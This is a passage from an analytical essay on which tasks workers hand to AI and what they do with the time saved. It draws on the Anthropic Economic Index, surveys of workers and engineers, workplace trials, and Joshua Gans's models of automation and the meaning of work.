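These comparisons require enough unexposed tasks to compare with, and computer work has fewer and fewer of them. Anthropic calculated from the 2023 scores, weighting tasks by the time people spend on them, that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematics and 90% in office and administrative jobs. AI has become much better since then, as the JobBench scores show.

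The scoring method makes the problem worse, because a task gets the top score of 1 once AI halves the time it takes. Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts one to 25 minutes and the other to two minutes. Both score 1, although a firm would have far more reason to automate the second. As AI improves, more tasks reach the top score and the differences between them disappear from the data.

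Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 scores identify the tasks for which Anthropic's records show substantial use of Claude at work. Given one task with such use and one without, the scores rank the task with use higher about 77% of the time, where 50% is chance. The scores do this well partly because Anthropic's measure of use leaves out any task that scored 0. Among tasks that scored at least 0.5, the figure drops to 54%. The 2026 ratings do better on these tasks, at 64–67%, but they still miss much of what determines use.

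If nearly all computer tasks become exposed to AI, the result that Ranjit and colleagues reported will fade, because exposed tasks would then be about as enjoyable as computer work in general. AI would be able to do both the tasks people love and the ones they find pointless, so exposure would no longer predict which will be automated first. Computer work would still be more exposed than manual work or work that needs a person in the room, so cleaners and nursing assistants would remain less exposed than accountants.

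In the newest ratings, from Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 models, only about 30–39 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, even when tasks that need extra software get half credit. But those models are fairly small, and their ratings assume an AI agent without access to a company's internal data or custom software, both of which companies can supply. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, in which developers can train AI to do a whole office job.

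Once AI can do most of the tasks in an office, which ones it takes over depends on factors that exposure doesn't measure, such as cost and the law. The task of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies has the top exposure score in the 2023 ratings. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but reported in March 2026 that it had not seen Claude do it.

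## What people hand to AI in practice

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, but chatbot companies also have records of what their customers ask for. The most detailed public record is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Surveys of workers cover a wider range of people in less detail, and a study of Anthropic's engineers gives some idea of how people choose what to hand over.

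### How Anthropic turns conversations into tasks

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude read the conversations instead of a person. It matched each one to a task on O\*NET's list and estimated whether it was for work, whether Claude had succeeded, and how long a skilled person would have taken alone. Anthropic compared some of these judgments with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and says only that their general direction is reliable.

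Software work is the most common use of Claude. Computing and mathematical occupations have only 4% of US jobs, but their tasks made up a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API records. The most common single task, fixing software errors, accounted for 6% of conversations and 10% of API records.

Of the Claude.ai conversations, 46% were for work, 19% were for coursework and 35% were personal, but all of them count toward some occupation's tasks. A student's request for help with an essay can therefore count as evidence that AI is doing part of a teacher's job.

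Automation was also more common in the API records, at about three-quarters of use, than on Claude.ai, at 45% of conversations. In those Claude.ai conversations, users asked Claude to do a task with little further input or only corrected its attempts. In another 52%, they worked on the task with Claude or asked it for explanations or feedback. Office and administrative tasks, such as sorting email, processing documents and scheduling, made up 13% of API records, up three percentage points since August. These tasks best fit the promise that AI will take over rote work, but their share is still much smaller than that of software.

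### Tasks that need more schooling

The January edition also compared the tasks people bring to Claude with all the tasks in the economy. O\*NET doesn't list how much education each task needs, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the task's wording, based on the education levels of whole occupations. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model's estimate for their task of searching for laws and court decisions was 17.7 years, because the task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

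The average was 13.2 years for all tasks and 14.4 for those in the Claude.ai records. Anthropic weighted both averages by how many people work in each occupation, not by how often people used Claude for each task. A task needed only 15 conversations to count toward the second average, while about 60,000 conversations in the sample were about fixing software errors. The gap therefore reflects which tasks people have tried with Claude, not how much of the work they have handed over.

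Anthropic then imagined that every task in the Claude.ai records disappeared from people's jobs, and looked at what would be left. For travel agents, the remaining work would need less education. For real estate managers, it would need more:

| Occupation | Tasks in the records (years of schooling) | Tasks that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5), calculating costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) |
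| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architects, meeting with boards |

The executives promise outcomes like the real estate managers', but the net effect across the economy was closer to the travel agents'. Radiologists would also fare badly. Claude covered few of their tasks, but it did well at the two that take most of their time, interpreting images and writing reports. It couldn't do the hands-on or administrative parts of the job.

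Anthropic uses a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to suggest what might happen to pay and employment if schooling were a good measure of expertise. Travel agents would become more numerous and earn less, while real estate managers would become fewer and earn more. But schooling can be a poor measure of expertise. Connecting wires to circuit breakers takes expertise, though the model rates it as needing little schooling. Neither schooling nor expertise shows whether people enjoy a task.

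Some of these tasks also probably aren't leaving the jobs they belong to. In its later data, Anthropic found that travel itineraries were among the most common plans people made with Claude for personal reasons. Many of these people were probably travelers, not travel agents. A traveler who plans a trip this way may never call an agent, so the agent loses the whole sale, including the ticket printing and the payment. This seriously threatens the agent's job but doesn't make it duller.

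The skew toward educated work probably has more to do with who uses Claude than with how much time it saves, because people seem to gain about as much from handing over an hour of simple work as an hour of complex work. By Claude's own estimates, it made tasks that need a high school education 9 times faster and those that need a college degree 12 times faster, which saves 53 and 55 minutes per hour of work. Claude succeeded in 70% of conversations below high school level and 66% of college-level ones. Multiplying the savings by these success rates gives about 37 minutes for the simpler work and 36 for the harder work, if this calculation is roughly right.

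### What a task's wage measures

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) valued each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average value of tasks in Claude.ai conversations fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, which is still above the national average wage.

The fall happened because coding moved from Claude.ai to the API, where the average wage rose, and because more people asked simple questions about things like sports and the weather. It was not caused by office workers delegating their chores. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell by about as much. The index assigns even a question about a sports result the wage of an occupation that does similar work.

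An occupation's wage measures what the market pays for the whole job, not how much the worker values each task. In Anthropic's data, marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors earn $37. In the index, a marketing manager's most tedious paperwork therefore has more than twice the value of the writing that editors in the Stanford survey wanted to keep.

The wage figures are still useful for testing whether AI use starts with work that has a low market value. On Claude.ai, at least, it started with well-paid work and then spread to less well-paid work. Anthropic explains this as a normal adoption curve, in which the first users have specialized, valuable uses for a new technology and later users try it on everything. Conversations about AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups came disproportionately from long-standing users, while newer users were more likely to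 ask about haikus and party food. This is evidence about which people came first, not about whether any one person starts with low-value tasks and moves up. Testing that would require records that follow the same people over time.

Users also seem to care more about quality when the work is well paid. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time, cost more to use. For every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API.

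### Computing power and what people get for it

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude sort the outputs of conversations into more than 30 types, such as documents, explanations and apps. When people used Claude for work, the most common outputs were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

Anthropic also roughly estimated the computing power each conversation used by counting tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, including its own reasoning. It compared these counts with the wages of the occupations that usually do the work. Work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. There are big exceptions, such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, though conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

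Better-paid occupations use more tokens partly because they use AI to produce different things. Creating an app takes more than three times as many tokens as a typical conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Differences like these account for 44% of the link between wages and tokens. People also wrote about 1.5 times as many messages in the conversations linked to the best-paid work. Anthropic interprets this as AI helping well-paid workers more than replacing them. That is plausible, although people also write more messages when the first few answers are wrong.

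This analysis again measures value by an occupation's wage, not by what anyone paid for the output. A report that nobody reads therefore counts as much as one that wins a contract, if the same kind of worker would have written both.

The June data also include a rating, from 1 to 5, of how many decisions people left to Claude. They left the fewest when they asked for calculations and translations, and the most when they asked for apps, games and presentations. Leaving decisions to AI is different from automating a task. Someone who asks for a translation and accepts the result has automated the task, even though the original text settles most of the choices. Someone who asks for a website has left the layout, wording and colors to Claude. People now let AI make many of the choices in open-ended work, whereas earlier machines took over work that involved few choices.

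People do some of this work for pleasure. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and most of those were about fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. The records don't show how much of the writing people did themselves, but they evidently use AI for things they value as well as things they want to get rid of.

### Whose work the records cover

These figures all describe Anthropic's customers, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. Anthropic cites work by Bick and colleagues (2025) showing that white-collar workers are far more likely to adopt AI, so another company's records would probably also lean toward office work, though perhaps less toward code. About half of Microsoft's Copilot chats supported analysis and similar thinking, which is consistent with a lean toward office work.

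Claude's users differ from the US workforce. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of them and matched about 9,700 to up to 20 of their sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations and 23% in management, which accounts for 7% of US jobs. Only 12% were women, yet Anthropic's study of the labor market found that women are overrepresented in the occupations whose tasks appear most in Claude's records. For many of these occupations, the records may therefore reflect programmers or managers using AI for tasks that usually belong to other people's jobs.

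Among respondents, the share of sessions that Anthropic classified as automation was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after adjusting for occupation. A sample with more women might show less automation and more collaboration.

In the survey, Anthropic asked people who already use AI a lot what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their work. Over half also hoped to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, or to have careers that still mattered. But Anthropic didn't ask which of their own tasks they found tedious, so the survey can't show whether they had handed those tasks to AI.

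More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often described work that needs judgment and knowledge of context. Those with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. These answers reflect what respondents thought AI couldn't do, which may have little to do with what they enjoy.

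### Tasks that have moved from people to AI

Surveys of the whole workforce avoid the problem of studying only one company's customers. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common office tasks. Twenty percent said that AI now did all or mostly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common of these tasks was analyzing data (7.1% of all respondents), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

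These percentages depend partly on how many people do each task. It is more informative to look only at people who do the task and ask how many use AI for it:

| Task | Share of those who do it who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% |
| Analyzing data | 46% |
| Reading work documents | 39% |
| Maintaining records | 25% |

Software design ranked first of the ten tasks, and maintaining records, the classic example of work people would be glad to lose, ranked last. AI did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of the people who design systems or software, and for less than 7% of the people who do each of the other tasks. The sample for each task is small, and employers may already have automated much of their record-keeping with older software, leaving people with the cases that are hard to automate. Even so, this ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim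 that AI automates the least valued work first.

The question about coworkers and contractors also shows why it matters who is valuing the task. A manager who used to send a spreadsheet to a junior analyst had already decided it wasn't the best use of her time. When she gives it to AI instead, she is handing over a task she values little, but it may have been the analyst's most interesting work and the way he was learning the job.

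Evidence from companies suggests that this kind of switch affects hiring before it affects existing employees. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as staff used more AI agents. A survey of employed adults doesn't include people who were never hired, so the 20% figure probably understates how much work has moved.

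### How engineers at Anthropic choose

Usage records show which tasks people hand to AI, but not why. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The interviewees mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, well defined, low-stakes or boring, or that were simple but outside their own expertise. One said that Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was. Interviewees kept for themselves the strategy and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization.

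This is direct evidence that people who can choose tend to hand over work they don't enjoy. The survey's respondents estimated that, on average, they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their work with Claude themselves, which means they would have enjoyed more than half of it.

The 44% figure alone doesn't show whether these engineers were choosing dull work to hand over, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about enjoyment only for work done with Claude. If they dislike 44% of all their work, they are handing over dull and enjoyable tasks at the same rate, but if they dislike only 20%, they are favoring dull tasks quite strongly. The average is also approximate because respondents picked from five broad bands, such as 40–60%.

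The boundary between the work people gave to AI and the work they kept moved during the study period. Anthropic analyzed 200,000 of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Between February and August 2025, the share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%. These are shares of a growing total, so they don't prove that people were doing less design themselves. But interviewees said planning was among the tasks they kept, and several said the boundary was shifting. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. In this comparison, the engineer used the tool more because they had come to trust the directions, not because they valued the commute less.

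Anthropic's engineers are about the most favorable group one could find for this sort of study. They know the technology well, and their employer sells it. They also have a lot of say over how they work, while a call-center worker whose employer installs an AI system does not, whichever tasks she finds boring or exciting. The engineers' answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

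### Work that nobody would have done

Respondents also estimated that no one would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Their examples included nice-to-have interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand. Among the Claude Code sessions, 8.6% were for fixing "papercuts", the staff's term for small annoyances that people usually put off.

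When AI does a task that nobody would otherwise have done, it isn't substituting for a person. Suppose a dashboard would save a team $60 worth of time but take two hours of an engineer's time, at a cost of $200, so nobody builds it. If AI brings the total cost down to $30, including the engineer's time to check the work, building the dashboard gains the company $30 without taking a task from anyone.

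Tasks that nobody did before AI may well be the least valuable to the employer, since they weren't worth paying a person to do. They would be good evidence that AI does a lot of low-value work, but not that it relieves people of such work, as workers have been promised, because workers weren't doing these tasks. AI may even add to their load, because somebody has to ask for a dashboard, for example, and check its figures.

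Usage records count this new work along with everything else. In the January data, for example, companies used Claude through the API to write personalized sales emails to strangers. Some salespeople used to write such emails by hand, but surely not in such numbers. The share of new work is hard to measure because it depends on people's guesses about what would have happened without AI, and they may wrongly say that nobody would have done a task that a new hire would eventually have taken on. If the estimate of 27% is even roughly right for other users, though, the records can't be read as a list of tasks that people have given up.

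### Ease of checking as a rival explanation

People's choice of what to hand to AI may depend more on whether they can check the result than on whether they value the task. As in the model of chains by Demirer and colleagues, handing over a task is worthwhile only if instructing the AI and checking its work, including any failed attempts, takes less time than doing the task by hand.

Suppose fixing a software bug takes an hour by hand. Describing it to an AI takes four minutes, running the tests takes another four, and the AI gets it right two times in three. The expected time to get a correct fix is 8 ÷ ⅔, or 12 minutes. Now suppose reconciling a set of old records also takes an hour by hand, explaining the task to the AI takes five minutes, and checking the result takes 40 because someone has to go back to the original documents. With the same success rate, the expected time is 45 ÷ ⅔,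 or about 68 minutes, so even a clerk who hates the task would save time by doing it herself.

Low value and ease of checking often predict the same thing, so the cases that matter are the ones where they don't:

| Task | If people hand over what they value least | If people hand over what is easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dull and easy to check, such as converting a file | AI does it | AI does it |
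| Enjoyable and easy to check, such as writing code that has tests | A person does it | AI does it |
| Dull and hard to check, such as reconciling old records | AI does it | A person does it |
| Enjoyable and hard to check, such as setting a strategy | A person does it | A person does it |

For the second row, the evidence favors ease of checking. Many programmers love writing code, but it is the task people most often give to Claude and the one US workers most often use AI for. For the third row, the only evidence is the low use of AI for maintaining records. This also fits, because checking that someone has copied a number correctly can take about as long as copying it.

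However, ease of checking has its own confounders. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks with clear right answers, so AI is also better at them. Programmers are early adopters and build tools for themselves. A better test would have the same people rate their tasks for both enjoyment and ease of checking, and record which ones they handed over. The interviews suggest both would matter. People may first rule out the tasks they can't check, then start with whichever of the remaining tasks bore them.

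Stakes matter as well, because people needn't check carefully if a mistake would do little harm. Low stakes are similar to low value, but a task people value little can still have high stakes. Recording a drug dose is a chore for a nurse, for example, but a wrong figure could kill a patient.

More recent evidence suggests that checking AI's work has become a bigger constraint as AI has improved. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. In Axios' *Anthropic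 study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, said that the value of a research summary Claude produces in minutes depends on the user's skill in evaluating it. Axios noted that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, though reporting a shortage of human attention does not obviously serve that interest.

In many workplaces, managers decide what to hand over to AI, and they may not consider how enjoyable a task is or how easy it is to check. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's interviews with companies, where one approach was to move people toward the tasks that AI "can't yet accomplish". Under that approach, an employee keeps her favorite task only until AI can do it, and she may be given a task she dislikes because AI is bad at it.

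## What workers do with the time AI saves

How much workers gain from handing a dull task to AI depends partly on what they do with the time saved. They may move to tasks they value more, do more of the tasks they already had, or check the AI's output. Their employer may also decide that it needs fewer people, which studies of employed workers tend to miss.

### Less email

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its Copilot assistant with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half got Copilot inside the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports six months of data on both groups from the software's records, so the results don't depend on workers' memory or their enthusiasm for the tool.

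Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, an average that includes many people who hardly used it. The saving was about 3.6 hours for workers who, because they had access, used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They answered as many email threads as before. Email is a necessary chore for most office workers, so this part of the result is close to what the executives promise.

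It is less clear what the regular users did with the time they saved on email. They gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day with no email activity. They could have spent those blocks on strategy, a spreadsheet or the news. Measures that might have reflected more ambitious work barely changed. People spent about as long in meetings and in Word as before, and they were the main author of about as many documents. About a quarter of the time saved on email was outside regular working hours, so some of it probably became free time.

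Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change how she handles email without asking anyone, but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or take on a new responsibility. For the median worker with Copilot, only about 12% of close colleagues had it too. Workers with more colleagues who had Copilot didn't change their habits significantly more, but even in their teams only 37% had access on average. If this explanation is right, an assistant can free up a few hours of someone's week, but a manager has to give them better work to do in that time.

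### More coding and more clients

Some programmers did move toward work they prefer. In 2022, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, gave free access to its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, to people who maintain popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. It chose the projects by an internal ranking. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared developers whose projects ranked just above and just below the cutoff, who should otherwise be much alike, using data on 187,489 developers over two years.

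Among developers who qualified, coding's share of activity on the site rose by 5.4 percentage points. The share spent on project management, such as sorting through other people's bug reports and reviewing their proposed changes, fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. Earlier surveys had found that these developers would rather write code than manage projects.

The AI didn't take over the project management, however. It made coding easier, so people coded more and did fewer chores. They also asked others for help less often and worked in smaller groups, with about 17 fewer collaborators than the comparison group's 22. This might please developers who like working alone, but it is a loss for those who like the community.

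The size of the effect is hard to believe. Only about 16% of the developers who qualified ever used Copilot, compared with 10% of those who just missed out. If the users alone caused a 10-point fall in the average, they would have had to cut project management by more than 60 points on average, yet it initially made up only about 40% of activity. Some of the fall probably has another cause, such as differences between the projects on either side of the cutoff. The estimated effects also weakened after the first three quarters, and they are based on counts of actions on the site, which are a rough guide to hours.

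Chloe Xie and her co-author Choi surveyed 277 accountants and studied detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time from tedious, routine data entry to work such as business communication and quality assurance. They also finalized monthly statements 7.5 days faster, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Xie told MIT Sloan that people intrinsically "want to do creative judgment-based work".

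However, the same accountants supported 55% more clients a week, which is largely more of the same work. If an accountant used to spend 20% of her week talking to clients and put all of the 8.5 percentage points of her time into those conversations, she would have 43% more time for 55% more clients, so each client would get slightly less of her attention. Quality assurance is also a form of checking, though the researchers count it among the high-value tasks. Since firms were not assigned to AI at random, some of the difference may exist because growing firms buy the software sooner.

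### What Danish workers did with the time

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied a far broader group in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including journalists, teachers, office clerks and software developers.

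Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. About 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could evidently give more than one answer, since the figures add up to more than 100%. The answers don't show whether the other tasks were better, because "other" could mean a long-postponed project or the next item in a queue.

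Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on recorded pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Little of the benefit therefore seems to have reached workers as higher pay or shorter recorded hours in the first two years. Any gain would have come through the content of their work, which the records don't cover.

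Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, often moving into IT support or office support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. The switchers were too few to affect the average, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to change jobs. Still, workers may have to change jobs to get better work out of AI.

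### Checking the machine's work

Some tasks exist only because of AI. Among Danish chatbot users whose employers did not promote chatbots, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with around 17% of those whose employers promoted chatbots. Of the new tasks that involved AI, 42% were for producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Another 35% were for reviewing the output or making sure it met ethical and legal rules, and 26% were for fitting AI into the workplace.

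Other people's use of AI also creates work. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had a new workload because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use. Chatbots had not saved these teachers any time, and catching students who cheat is unlikely to be the work that drew them to teaching.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. In the second survey, 82% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Reviewing code was the only one of six activities that took them more time, on average, than it would have without AI. Among those who answered the questions both times, the balance of work shifted from designing, writing and restructuring code toward reviewing, testing and debugging it.

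The increase in reviewing time was small, and engineers still reported spending less time on testing than they would have without AI. The researchers recruited most participants through their own networks, and over 40% lived in New Zealand. Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of the missing time went into telling the AI what to do, judging the result and correcting it, which they call "supervisory engineering work." It wasn't on their list of activities because they proposed it after seeing the answers, so they couldn't measure how many hours it takes.

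Hoffmann and colleagues found that AI led programmers to do more coding. This doesn't necessarily contradict Vella and Blincoe, because a programmer can submit more code while spending less time writing it. The engineers also said that much of what they no longer wrote was repetitive boilerplate, which few people would miss. Copilot in 2022 mostly completed lines of code as a programmer typed, so the programmer still did the coding. As AI writes more of the code on its own, more of the programmer's work consists of giving instructions and reviewing.

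AI agents extend this pattern beyond programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff use the company's coding agent, Codex, for recruiting, sales and planning as well as software. It also reports that heavier use involves assigning tasks, reviewing results and coordinating several lines of work. Neither OpenAI's staff nor Anthropic's are typical workers, and Anthropic's would need much of their week to read what their agents produce.

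People may not do all this checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking less when they were short of time, when the stakes seemed low or when they had come to trust the system. One said that after seeing it do a good job, "then I become mindless". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers disagree about whether a person needs to review every change an agent makes or only the risky ones. Less checking would free more time for other work, but it would leave whoever relies on the result to deal with the errors. For example, a developer might save 20 minutes by skipping a review, and a customer might then lose a day to a bug that the review would have caught.

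### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists can often choose their own projects, so they should be well placed to turn saved time into better work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Those who saved time overall saved an average of nearly seven hours a week and put most of it back into research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

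In Peter Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who saved research time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

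Saving time with AI also hasn't removed the slowest steps in research. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. In an afternoon, AI can suggest twenty proteins to study, but a laboratory may need months to test one. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of the scientists and shrunk for about 25%.

Whether this makes a scientist's job better depends on which part she likes. In many fields, checking a prediction means running an experiment, and some biologists would rather be at the bench than reading papers. Others went into science for the ideas, and they now share that part with AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose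 what to investigate, whereas those working on a specific question usually supplied the question themselves. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise.

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists said AI had made research agendas in their field broader and more ambitious. Yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. This casts doubt on the idea that people spend the time they save on the most valuable work. A scientist who needs to publish may be better off choosing a safe project, even if a risky one would be worth more to society.

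### The last ten percent

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the remaining work could expand to fill the day, leaving people employed and far more productive. The economist Joshua Gans replied that this might happen, but that the job might also shrink and need fewer people. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans sets out what the result depends on.

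Suppose a lawyer spends 40 hours on a case, 36 reviewing documents and four working out a strategy with the client. If AI does the review and she spends four hours checking it, a case takes eight hours. If she then takes on five cases a week instead of one, she spends 20 hours on strategy and 20 on checking. She does five times as much of the interesting work, but spends half her week on checking that she didn't have to do before.

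If AI cuts the time a case takes from 40 hours to 8, a lawyer needs five times as many cases to fill her week. If lower prices only double demand, a firm whose five lawyers handled five cases a week now has ten, which take 80 hours, or two lawyers' time. The other three lose their jobs, though the two who stay may have better ones than before.

In work with Avi Goldfarb, Gans describes a mechanism that could save some of those jobs. He assumes that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks, and that a weak result in one spoils the whole. Once a machine does one task, the worker can do the others more carefully. If the lawyers spend 12 hours on each client's strategy instead of four, a case takes 16 hours and the firm needs four lawyers for its ten cases. This saves jobs only if the extra care improves the service and clients will pay for it. The mechanism is the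 strongest version of Amodei's argument, because the remaining task is then valuable to the worker, the employer and the customer.

In other jobs, the tasks AI leaves could be worse. Gans raises the possibility, which Anthropic also saw for travel agents, that pay could fall if AI took workers' most expert tasks. But interest and pay may not move together. If AI answers all the easy questions at a call center, a worker is left with the hardest calls, which may take more skill and also be the ones she dreads.

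A firm can also split the remaining tasks among different workers. In Gans's example, AI starts to read a hospital's medical images. The hospital might have each radiologist both consult with other doctors and oversee the AI, or it might have a senior clinician do the consultations and hire a specialist to monitor the AI. The second arrangement gives one person the more desirable part of the old job and another person the checking, so whether the remaining work is better depends on which worker is considered.

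Working hours can also change. Gans argues that people sometimes put extra effort into tasks they enjoy, and deadlines or pressure from managers can have the same effect. A programmer who no longer has to write documentation may spend her evenings perfecting a tool she loves, without earning more. Payroll records would show no change, and the Danish payroll records could also miss unrecorded hours.

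None of the workplace studies covers a job that is 90% automated. In the Copilot trial, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, and the accountants reallocated about as much time. Early savings may come from peripheral chores like email rather than a job's main tasks. The software engineers are further along in automating their work, and their experience suggests that some of the last 10% will be work that AI created.

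## Whether AI changes the meaning of the work people keep

AI can change how a worker feels about a task even if she still does it herself. A translator whose clients still want human translations may take less pride in her work because she knows software could produce a draft in seconds. Researchers who count the tasks that AI has taken over would miss this loss. It might be greatest in the work people value most, since few people mind that software could do their filing.

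### A machine that nobody uses

Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on their contribution. In the model, once a machine can credibly do the work, people feel less needed, even if their employer never buys the machine and the work stays as useful as before.

Suppose a hospital employs a woman to write leaflets that explain treatments to patients. She could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, in work that means nothing to her. Producing something patients can use is worth $3 an hour to her, and knowing that they depend on her is worth another $7, so she accepts a wage of $20. A developer then demonstrates software that writes equally good leaflets. Running it costs $24 for the amount she writes in an hour, so at her current wage the hospital has no reason to replace her. But she no longer believes that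 patients depend on her. Without that $7, she needs $27 to stay, and at that wage the hospital would pay the developer a license fee of up to $3 on top of the running cost.

| Per hour of the writer's work | Before the demonstration | Afterwards, if the hospital keeps her | Afterwards, if the hospital buys the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays | $20 | $27 | $27 |
| Writer's pay plus satisfaction | $30 | $30 | $30, in another job |
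| Developer's fee | $0 | $0 | $3 |
| Combined loss | none | $7 | $4 |

The demonstration created the demand for the software. The developer could not have covered the software's running costs before, but can now earn $3 an hour. Gans calls the harm to others a "meaning externality" because the developer causes it without paying for it. After the demonstration, buying the software is the less wasteful choice, since the satisfaction is gone either way. The damage comes from demonstrating software that is more expensive than the person it could replace.

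In this example, the writer's pay goes up by $7, but she is no better off. Anyone who looked only at the hospital's payroll would think AI had made her better off.

Wages don't always adjust fully, and Gans shows that workers then bear some of the loss. If the hospital raises her pay only to $25, she is $2 an hour worse off. If a contract holds her pay at $20, she is $7 worse off, and she may stay anyway because she would forfeit her pension or can't find another job quickly. The fixed wage does protect her from replacement, because the software costs more, at $24. So the workers with the most secure jobs may be the ones who lose the most meaning without compensation.

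Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish payroll data offer limited evidence on which case is more common. If chatbots had made many users feel dispensable and employers had fully compensated them, users' pay should have risen, but on average it did not. Either users had lost little meaning or employers weren't compensating them for the loss. But the study compared users with similar non-users, and a chatbot that makes a whole occupation feel replaceable would affect both groups.

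### What a developer gains by building for meaningful work

Firms have less reason to automate pleasant work when workers accept lower pay to do it. This protection from automation is weaker in Gans's model, because some of the satisfaction that leads workers to accept lower pay depends on there being no machine.

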